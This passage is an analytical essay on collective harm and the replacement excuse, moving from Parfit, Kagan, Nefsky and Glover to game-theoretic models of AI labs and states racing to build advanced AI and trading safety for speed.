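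Parfit considers two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. One is that each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to a thousand people, which comes to the same total as before. The other is that the torturers together cause great suffering, and each of them knowingly takes part. To choose between them, Parfit imagines that only one torturer turns up for work, on a day when the victims are already in fairly bad pain from natural causes. This torturer presses his button once, with the same effect as on any other day. If he does nothing wrong, the tiny amounts of pain can't be what made the torturers' acts wrong. Parfit is inclined to think that the lone torturer does act wrongly, but many people disagree, so Parfit prefers to rely on what the group does together.

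Parfit also thinks ordinary morality works best in small communities, where anyone who did great harm did it to a few people, who would know whom to resent. Someone whose acts slightly affect millions may do as much harm without giving anyone a serious complaint.

### Kagan's reply from expected effects

Consequentialists judge acts only by their consequences, so they cannot easily appeal to what a group does together. Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that they don't need to, because any one person's act might be the one that makes the difference.

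His main example is buying a chicken from a shop whose supplier treats its birds cruelly. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 he sells. If he sells 67 in a day, he orders two crates, and he would have ordered two even if any one customer had stayed away. If he sells exactly 75, he orders three crates, and any one customer could have reduced the order to two by staying away. A customer who doesn't know the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is the suffering of one chicken.

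Suppose n people act, one of the acts triggers a total harm B, and each is equally likely to be the trigger. The expected harm of each act is then B/n. If all the acts together produce a benefit g, each produces g/n. Whenever B is greater than g, each act's expected harm is greater than its benefit, so each person should refrain.

The torturers seem to be a counterexample, because no single turn of a switch appears to trigger anything. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. If someone asked the victim at every setting whether he was in pain, he would say no at the lowest and yes at the highest, so his answer must change at some point. The change could be slight. He might report mild discomfort 10 times out of 100 at one setting and 11 times at the next. But Kagan thinks a change in someone's spontaneous report of how he feels shows a change in the feeling itself, so at least one turn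 must have made the pain worse.

Nefsky replied to Kagan in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm* (2011). She denies that two experiences must feel different whenever a person describes them differently. Someone looking along a row of colour patches that shade from red into orange will stop saying "red" at some patch, but may see no difference between that patch and the one before it. She also doubts that every case of gradual damage has a trigger. There may be no exact number of fish at which a lake's population loses its ability to recover. If there isn't, nobody can say that catching one more fish has a small chance of causing the collapse.

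Nefsky's objection is stronger for pain than for fish. Nobody knows how many fish a lake can lose, and the number depends on weather and luck, but such a number may still exist in a given year. The argument about pain is harder to settle because it depends on what words like "pain" mean in borderline cases. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) judges that Nefsky exposed serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but did not show that his conclusion was false.

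Even where a trigger exists, the expected effect of an act may be smaller than Kagan supposes, as Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*. Suppose a shop orders 300 chickens a week, throws away what it can't sell, and would reduce its order only if sales fell below 200. If sales always lie between 240 and 260, one customer has almost no chance of saving a bird. But if enough people stopped buying, the order would eventually fall, so a purchase near the threshold must have far more than the average effect. A customer who has no idea how close sales are to the threshold should still expect to have roughly the average effect.

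People can also misjudge how much margin for error there is. The tester who knew that the laboratory software mislabelled chemicals was relying on a human check that another team had removed.

In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that a good answer to the excuse that one's own part makes no difference must explain how one person's act can help to bring about the result. Other moral considerations can then build on this explanation. On her view, it is not enough by itself to say that someone took part in something bad if taking part did nothing to bring it about.

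The dispute over imperceptible pain matters less for a technology race, where the harm is mostly a risk of disaster. A one-in-a-million increase in risk is real whether or not anyone can feel it. Parfit gives the example of engineers who ignore any one-in-a-million chance that a reactor component will fail on a given day and cause a catastrophe. With 100 reactors, each containing 100 such components, that risk is repeated a million times in 100 days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 percent. An engineer who skips a safety test because it removes so little risk is making the same mistake. If a disaster would kill a million people, raising its probability by one in a million adds one death on average.

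### Someone else will do it

Glover's example of the replacement argument is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he correctly says that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Few people would want to accept this excuse, since a hired killer or a guard at Bergen-Belsen could have used it too. Glover nevertheless thinks that anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences will find it hard to answer.

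A familiar answer is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, but the philosopher David Lyons pointed out that the result depends on how the act is described. It would be terrible if every scientist developed weapons, but if each did so only when an equally good scientist would otherwise have taken the post, there would be no more weapons than before. Describing the act fully therefore raises the original question again of what difference one person makes.

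Glover suggests looking for consequences that the scientist has left out. If he refuses the job, he can look for useful work, whereas the next applicant may not care whether his work is useful. He can also campaign against the research without seeming a hypocrite, and his refusal may make the job less respectable among colleagues who know him. A scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly and hold the project back would have to lie every day, and Glover doubts that people can easily confine that habit to one part of their lives. An employee who joins a reckless firm hoping to quietly restrain it faces the same problem.

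Some side effects reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency and the fall in confidence leads others to sell. Glover calls this a spiral, and the same could happen if each refusal made the next one easier. But he admits that side effects won't always be enough to justify refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may influence nobody by refusing a job, and taking it may then have better consequences overall.

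Many people would still want him to refuse. Glover calls this view the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person should take no part in the lie, even if it comes to rule the world. Refusal can have this kind of value even when it stops nothing, as when the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project to build the atomic bomb. Glover admires such people but doesn't think it follows that they always choose rightly. Someone who refuses to take part in a wrong while others suffer as a result may be giving too much weight to his own virtue.

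Parfit's idea of acting together offers another answer, but only in some cases. In his example, a man drinks poison from X that would kill him within minutes, but Y kills him before it takes effect. Neither X nor Y changes whether the man dies, but both act wrongly because together they harm him. Two firms are in much the same position if each releases a product that would have caused the same disaster on its own. The scientist's case is different because if he takes the job, the other applicant does nothing, so there is no group that has done the harm together.

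Parfit then changes the case so that Y can save someone else's life only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man, quickly and painlessly. He thinks that Y acts rightly in this case. The example gives some support to a firm that joins a dangerous race to make it safer, but Y knows that the victim has already drunk the poison, while a firm usually knows only that its rivals might do the harm.

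*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) makes a related distinction. If everyone else is certain to cause a harm whatever one person does, that person has no reason to make a useless sacrifice, and the blame lies with the others. The problem arises when everyone follows the same moral theory and acts rightly by its standards, but together they cause a disaster. The replacement argument can have this result.

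### Calculating the difference

Let H be the harm that a firm would do by taking part, r the chance that someone replaces it if it refrains, and H′ the harm that the replacement would do. The harm that the firm prevents by refraining is then, on average,

H − rH′.

If H is 100, some possible results are as follows.

| Chance of replacement (r) | Harm done by the replacement (H′) | Harm prevented by refraining |
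|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 120 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 120 | −8 |

If a firm that refrains has an 80 percent chance of being replaced by an equally careful one, refraining still reduces expected harm by a fifth. If the replacement would do more harm, the benefit of refraining shrinks and can become negative. For example, if the firm would cause 100 units of harm and its replacement 120, refraining increases expected harm once the chance of replacement exceeds 100/120, or about 83 percent. A firm that believes it is in this position will conclude that it ought to take part. This is the careful developer's argument, and it is close to what Coxon said his former colleagues at Anthropic believed.

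The argument assumes, first, that the firm knows r. Rivals that would race anyway are not replacements, so the firm can count only the harm that happens because it stayed out, for example when customers it would have served buy a worse product. If only half of those customers would do so, r is about 0.5, and refraining prevents a harm of 40 even when H′ is 120.

The calculation is also sensitive to H′. When r is 0.9, taking part is better only if the replacement would do more than about 111 units of harm. A firm that estimates H′ at 120 when the true figure is 110 is off by less than 10%, but it wrongly concludes that taking part is better. Nobody can measure the danger of an unbuilt product that precisely, and the people estimating it usually stand to gain from one of the answers. Also, if two firms would each replace the other, they can't both be right that the other is more dangerous.

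Finally, the formula ignores what a new competitor does to the race itself. Its arrival may attract investors, raise the pay of scarce researchers or persuade rivals to cut their testing short. It may also make the race safer by sharing its research or by showing regulators that stricter precautions are practical. Let E be the net harm that its entry causes through others. Refraining then prevents

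H + E − rH′.

In the last row of the table, refraining is better if E is more than 8. A careful firm can therefore do less damage than its replacement would have done and still make matters worse by hurrying everyone else. E could also be negative, because the way rivals respond to one another differs between models of competition.

The argument can also make its own assumptions come true. Suppose four other firms could replace this one, and each would do so with probability s, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one steps in is

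r = 1 − (1 − s)⁴.

If s is 0.33, r is about 0.80. With H′ at 120, the firm then prevents a little harm by staying out. If the replacement argument makes the other firms somewhat more willing, s rises to 0.44 and r to about 0.90, and staying out does more harm than good. If the argument persuades them completely, r is 1 and each firm thinks that its own participation reduces the harm by 20, even though there would be no harm if they all refrained.

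Firms that cared only about reducing harm could thus end up in a stag hunt. Parfit advises people in such cases to consider not only which act is best given what everyone else is doing, but also whether they belong to a group that could do better together and whether they could persuade it to. A firm that cites its rivals' recklessness should therefore be able to say what it has done to get them to agree to stop.

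The calculation is different for the engineer's own resignation, because r is close to 1 and the effect depends on how her replacement compares with her. If she is unusually careful about safety, leaving could increase the harm, but if she is mainly unusually fast, leaving could reduce it by slowing the firm down.

### Do people act on the excuse?

Armin Falk and Nora Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), the best-known experiment on markets and moral restraint, used the same choice between 10 euros and a mouse's life as the later experiment on being pivotal. About 46 percent of those who decided alone took the money. In a second version, a seller in charge of a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide 20 euros, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Here, 72 percent of sellers were willing to trade for 10 euros or less, as were 76 percent in a market with nine sellers and seven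 buyers.

Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values, but the replacement excuse can explain only a small part of their result. The share of people willing to let a mouse die for money was 26 percentage points higher when one seller faced one buyer than when people chose alone, and 30 points higher in the larger market. A seller facing a single buyer could save the mouse by refusing, since nobody could replace her. Only in the larger market could sellers tell themselves that the buyer would go to someone else. Falk and Szech suggested other causes, including that two traders share the guilt, that people learn from watching others trade, and that bargaining draws attention to the price.

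Other researchers have questioned whether the market was the cause, because traders in the experiment had repeated chances to make a deal, while people deciding alone chose once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir found a similar pattern in a similar experiment, but moral behaviour also declined outside the market when people there could choose repeatedly. They concluded that repetition was responsible, not market interaction. Falk and Szech's observation therefore has some support, but their explanation looks doubtful. Repetition may be the more worrying cause for a technology race, since a firm that declines to cut a corner this year will face the same choice next year.

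Bartling and Özdemir tested the replacement excuse more directly in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023). They compared how often people took a selfish option when no one else could take it and when another participant could take it if they refused. If a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral, as with taking money that could have paid for leprosy treatment, the possibility of replacement made no clear difference. Where there was no such norm, people were more likely to act selfishly if someone else could do so in their place.

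This seems at odds with the later mouse experiment, in which people took the money more often in groups. One possible reason is that participants had no firm shared norm about the mice, since nearly half took the money even when they alone decided. The incentives also differed, because keeping the mice alive required eight people to refuse, whereas Bartling and Özdemir studied one person whom another might replace. No study has directly tested either explanation.

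If norms do block the excuse, an industry's shared opinion of an act matters as well as the number of rivals ready to do it. Working on an unsafe AI system isn't yet as widely condemned as stealing from the sick, and many people regard beating a foreign rival to it as a public service. A refusal might help to change that. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". In the example with four possible replacements, if one firm's refusal made each of the others less willing to step in, lowering s from 0.44 to 0.33, the refusal would prevent about 4 units of harm instead of adding 8. Bartling and Özdemir's experiment doesn't show that a single refusal can do this, because it compared situations where a norm already existed with situations where it didn't.

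## Models in which competition drives safety down

Firms can endanger one another even when each knows exactly how much risk it adds. Suppose three firms each have 100 at stake, and all three would lose everything if any of them caused a catastrophe. A firm that speeds up gains 5 but adds 3 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Its own expected loss from that added risk is 3, so it comes out about 2 ahead whatever the others do. If all three speed up and each still gains 5, the risk rises by 9 points and each firm's expected loss is about 9. Each ends up about 4 worse off than if nobody had sped up, which makes this a three-player prisoner's dilemma.

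When one firm speeds up, the expected loss to the three firms together is 9, but the firm ignores the 6 that falls on its rivals. It also ignores losses outside the industry. If people outside the industry would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, raising the risk by 3 percentage points adds 300 to their expected loss, which no firm counts. Merging the three firms would correct only the first omission. The merged firm would count all 9, so it would not speed up for a gain of 5, but it would for a gain of 10 because it would still ignore the 300.

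This closely resembles diffusion of responsibility, since a manager who felt a third of the responsibility for a loss of 9 would make the same choice as one who counted only the firm's own loss of 3. But the example doesn't depend on managers feeling less responsible as the number of firms grows. Each firm counts its own loss of 3 however many rivals it has, while the losses it ignores grow from nothing for a single firm to 6 with three firms and 27 with ten. Reminding managers of their responsibility would help only if it made them care about losses outside the firm.

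### Capability, safety and enmity

The example takes the gain from speed and the added risk as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead derives the risk from the choices of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

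A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that none of the *n* teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. If they all choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *es* more than losing, so the expected benefit is ε*es*/µ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n* and now runs an extra risk of ε when it does. The benefit equals the cost when

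*s* = µ/(*en*),

and teams choose complete safety if µ is at least *en*. When µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so cutting corners gains a team little. More enmity makes winning matter more. Adding teams lowers safety because each team wins less often, and so has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do.

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 2:

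| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, enmity 1** | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, enmity 0.5** | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Five teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to drop precautions, which is the only way it can win. When everyone knows everything, the danger depends on the leader's margin Δ over the team in second place. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so it will try only if *s* is above Δ/*e*. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore Δ/*e*. If its margin is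 0.2 and enmity is 1, it wins with a safety level of 0.2 and causes a disaster four times out of five.

When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk of disaster, because only weak teams take risks and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

The finding about information depends on a rather extreme assumption, that the slightest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), models races in which a lead improves a team's chances without guaranteeing victory. Two teams that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are close and cut corners on safety, or that they are far apart and feel less pressure to do so. When small leads decide the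 race, the first effect is larger, and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, as Armstrong and colleagues found when enmity was high. When luck matters more, public knowledge is often safer. The second case seems closer to AI development, where several research approaches may work and nobody knows which will work first.

Emery and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, partly because weaker teams take greater risks. Each team can also free-ride on the other's safety, which it has no reason to do when only the winner's precautions matter.

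Enmity can come from financial stakes as well as hatred, since a firm that would go bankrupt if it lost has good reason to fear a rival's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by the winner to give away a share of its profits. This makes losing less harmful, which lowers the effective enmity even if the teams like each other no better. If the teams value the recipients as much as their own success, giving away half the profits cuts the effective enmity in half. With two teams and full information, that would lower the risk in the table from 42 to 23 percent.

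### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between safety and speed as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. In the model, when the same industry resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

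A firm can have reason to join a race even when it would be better off if nobody raced. Suppose the winner gains 100 if its AGI is safe, every firm loses 200 if it isn't, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent whoever wins. Even a firm certain to win would expect 60 − 80, or −20. A firm with a one-in-three chance of winning can expect 20 − 80, or −60, but it can expect −80 if it stays out while the others race, because it still faces the disaster.

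The conclusion depends on how much the firm's withdrawal would lower the risk. If withdrawing would lower the chance of disaster from 40 percent to less than 30, the firm would lose less than 60 by staying out, and it would do better to leave. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the risk does fall when there are fewer competitors.

In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on how dangerous AGI is reverses at the critical market size. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, explained that extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms put some of them into precautions. A limit on computing power could therefore delay AGI in a small industry but make it more dangerous.

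Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a starker conclusion about two states deciding when to deploy AGI. Let *V* be its value, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the probability that it is safe and *D* the loss that each state suffers if it isn't. If the first state to deploy takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

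The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better than following whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose π is 0.8, *I* is 10 and *D* is 500. A state would rather lead than follow if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying it has a positive expected value only if it is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 100, the leader's expected payoff is −30 and the follower's is −100, so each state tries to deploy first. Doubling *D* to 1,000 leaves the lower limit at 12.5 but raises the upper one to 262.5, so a worse disaster widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

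But the payoffs omit the possibility that nobody deploys. Suppose a state thinks its rival will deploy with probability *q* if it waits, and that both states get zero if neither does. Waiting is then worth −*q*(1 − π)*D*, and deploying is better only when

π*V* − *I* > (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*.

With *V* at 100 and *D* at 500, the state deploys if *q* is above 30 percent. If *D* is 5,000, it deploys only if *q* is above 93 percent. The size of the disaster is irrelevant only when the rival is certain to deploy. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race is already under way, and notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins. The claim that no catastrophe is bad enough to deter a racer therefore holds only if the rival cannot be persuaded to leave the race.

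Different beliefs about safety make matters worse. If a state thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with a lower probability π₂, leading becomes more attractive by *D*(π₁ − π₂), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With *D* at 500 and probabilities of 80 and 70 percent, the premium is 50. The state would then deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, because its expected loss is 110 if it deploys and 150 if its rival goes first. The more the state fears a disaster, the sooner it deploys, which makes the careful developer's argument more urgent.

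### How much of the race comes from the prize

In the opening example, a firm gains 5 by speeding up. If the gain comes from customers getting a useful product sooner, all three firms can gain 5 together. If it comes from rivals, the gains cancel when everyone speeds up, and each firm ends up 9 worse off instead of 4. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the effect of this contest over rivals' gains from the effect of the hazard externality.

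Gan's model follows three AI labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, while 5 percent always goes to safety research. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any lab ends the prospects of all three. But finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

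To see why the labs hurry, Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. Labs that all slowed down together would lose only a month's discounting and would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points. A lab slowing down alone would also lose ground in the contest, which costs it as much as another 2.5 points. Because it suffers only a third of the hazard it creates, it demands three times the total:

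3 × (0.25 + 2.5) = 8.25 points.

Under different conditions, the labs choose as follows. The 37-month figure comes from putting that row's research share into Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| What pushes the labs to hurry, apart from discounting | Computing power spent on capability | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
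| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction that a common rule achieves. If the hazard externality is removed first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to everything it gains from speed, including its better chance at the prize. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders, but no single figure is its true share.

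Gan stresses that these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what real labs are doing. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore can't show that labs race this fast, and the large role of the contest follows partly from the assumption that they do. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share is 69 percent when it is counted first, 20 percent when it is counted second and 44 percent on average.

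In the model, no contest can make labs spend half their computing power on capability research if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk from AI at 5 to 10 percent. The researchers were not asked about a race at full speed, which should be more dangerous, but someone who thinks the risk is that low even in a race can't use these results to explain the race.

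The common rule is also less demanding than it sounds, because it maximises the combined payoff of the three labs and leaves out losses to everyone else. Outsiders would bear most of the harm from a global catastrophe, so they might want an even stricter rule, although they would also go without the benefits of AI for longer.

### What one firm can achieve

If one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Most of this drop comes from the first lab's own slowdown, since the risk would fall to about 61 percent even if its rivals did not react. A promise by all three to keep to the slower pace would not hold without enforcement, because each could gain by speeding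 up again.

The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as UChicago Harris describes it, gives a more hopeful result. If one firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, a large enough commitment can also slow rivals, but their response to slight restraint depends on the size of the prize. They slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving lab keeps, and speed up if it is small. Gan's main scenario is exactly on the boundary, where slight restraint has no effect on rivals.

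The number of competitors also matters in Gan's model. Two labs take nearly 28 months and face a 53 percent risk, while four push capability research to its limit, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 percent risk. These figures assume that, at a given pace, adding a lab doesn't in itself add danger. If each new lab does bring its own hazard, individual labs may slow down in response, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

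Better precautions reduce risk less than one might expect, because labs use some of the added safety to go faster. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to about 54 percent. For the same reason, Gan expects agreements that cover only safety controls, such as the White House accord of September 2026, to have little effect on speed.

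In Gan's model, however, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, even without the rule, if every lab immediately published all its capability findings. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance everyone's AI, so the lab would face the full danger its research created. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information doesn't contradict this, because teams in their model learn how far ahead a rival is but can't use the rival's discoveries to catch up. In practice, labs would fall well short of Gan's ideal by delaying some findings and keeping others secret, and foreign rivals outside the model could also use what they published.

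### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also encourage precautions. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled firms that buy access to an AI model from one provider and use it in their own products. A travel agency, for example, might run a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such mistakes lead to fines or damage the agency's reputation, and the agency can reduce them by paying for extra safety training.

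In this market, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profits. Fewer accidents lower a firm's costs, which lets it take sales from its rivals. With three firms whose products are partial substitutes (0.5 on a scale from unrelated to identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that a firm values a cut in its own accident costs about 1.7 times as highly as the industry would. In Gan's model, the desire to take business from rivals pushes firms towards speed instead.

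Adding competitors doesn't always raise safety, however. Each firm in Tsoy's model earns less as more rivals enter, so it has less to gain from cutting its costs and invests less in safety itself. The provider's safety work makes every firm's product safer, but the provider bargains with each firm separately and collects only part of what the improvement is worth to them. It may therefore invest too little, even when all the firms would be willing to pay it more.

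Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk, so the result doesn't contradict the models of dangerous races. The main difference is who bears the loss from an accident. In the opening example, a firm speeds up for a gain of 5 because it bears only 3 of the expected loss of 9, while its rivals bear the other 6. It would not speed up if it bore the whole loss. The agency with the bad chatbot is closer to bearing the whole loss itself, at least when customers notice the mistake and know whom to blame.

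The models also differ in what wins customers. Armstrong and colleagues assume that precautions always slow a team down and that the first to finish takes the prize. In Tsoy's model, firms keep selling alongside each other, and safety makes them more competitive. Which assumption is right depends on the danger as well as the industry. The engineer's firm could lose orders if its laboratory software often mislabelled chemicals, so competition would give it a reason to fix the labels. But competition could also lead it to skip a slow test for a rare failure that would harm people everywhere, since customers can't see that risk and a rival that skips the test will reach them first. A firm's good record on everyday mistakes is therefore weak evidence that it is careful about catastrophic ones.

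## Models in which rivals hold back together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these answers as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, which would put the firms in a stag hunt. The answers are weak evidence, since a firm in a prisoner's dilemma could say the same without being bound by it. But if the answers are sincere, the outcome depends on how confident each firm is that the others will hold back.

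### How much confidence restraint needs

In the earlier stag hunt table, a firm that holds back does better than it would by racing if its rival also holds back, by 3, and worse if its rival races, by 4. It should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 4/7 (about 57 percent) likely to do the same.

Shared danger lowers this threshold. Suppose that if one or both firms race, the risk of disaster lowers each firm's expected payoff by *d*. Only the payoff of 10 for mutual restraint is unaffected, so the threshold becomes 4/(7 + *d*), which is 40 percent when *d* is 3 and 20 percent when *d* is 13. It never reaches zero, because a firm whose rival races faces the same risk of disaster whatever it does and still loses 4 by holding back.

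Each firm also has to consider how confident the other is that it wants to hold back. Firm A may be certain that Firm B wants to hold back and still expect B to race, because B doubts that A wants the same. So even if both firms want to hold back, they may still race unless each knows that the other wants to.

### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also by Fudenberg and Koh, replaces this single choice with one that two firms make continuously. Each firm picks a speed between zero and one at which its capability grows. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, also between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time. The hazard,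 meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, can grow as the firm gets further above the threshold.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. The results are easiest to follow if the hazard is the same, λ, everywhere above the threshold. Two firms that start level at the threshold can race, in which case their profits grow at α − β, or keep to the threshold, in which case they grow at *g*(α − β). Racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth and exposes both firms to the hazard, so both prefer pacing if

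λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

A firm whose rival will race whatever happens makes a different comparison. Racing then adds (1 − *g*)α to the growth of its profits, because its own choice has no effect on the rival's progress. If it is in the lead, it can still remove the danger for a while by staying at the threshold until the rival catches up. It will do so only if

λ > (1 − *g*)α.

Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 15 percent, and safety advances at half the speed of a racing firm. If the hazard is below 2.5 percent a year, the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 2.5 and 10 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above 10 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. If safety advanced at 80 percent of racing speed, the two thresholds would fall to 1 and 4 percent, because firms would give up less growth by waiting. But if the hazard starts at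 zero and grows steadily with the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms.

In the middle range, a firm can't bring about pacing just by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader waits at the threshold for its rival to draw level. If the rival then slows down too, both are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and is about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed. That loss is small, but it is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to keep racing.

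The firms also have to start holding back early enough. If capability is already far above the threshold, pausing means a long wait with no growth while the danger continues, so the firms may prefer to keep racing.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Firms can keep each other to the slower pace by threatening to race if the other does. That threat is weaker when firms can hide their progress, as AI firms do when they use a model internally before releasing it. In another version of the model, a firm's progress becomes visible and starts to affect profits and danger only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races for a year while its rival keeps to half speed gains a lead equal to half a year of racing. The rival can start racing when it finds out, but it never catches up.

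With the growth rates above and a discount rate of 10 percent, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that pacing can survive a lag of up to about 11 months if the hazard is 3 percent a year, and nearly five years if it is 5 percent. Above 10 percent, pacing can survive any lag. Hidden progress therefore undermines pacing most when pacing is only slightly better than racing. Shortening the lag, for instance by letting an outside evaluator follow internal research, makes pacing possible in more cases but doesn't guarantee it, since racing together is an equilibrium at every lag.

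This differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information can make a race more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose only once and can't reward each other's restraint.

### When stopping is final

In *Racing to Ruin*, firms advance at full speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. The danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so the danger ends once both firms stop.

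If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and will then have no reason to continue alone. The race also continues at least as far as a firm without serious competition would go.

These limits can be far apart. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for market share and the hazard rises as the technology advances. A firm without competition would stop after 1.9 units of time. Two rivals who observe each other perfectly would also stop eventually, but they can go on for 3.5 units. By the paper's formulas, the chance of a disaster before they stop is about 44 percent in the first case and 78 percent in the second.

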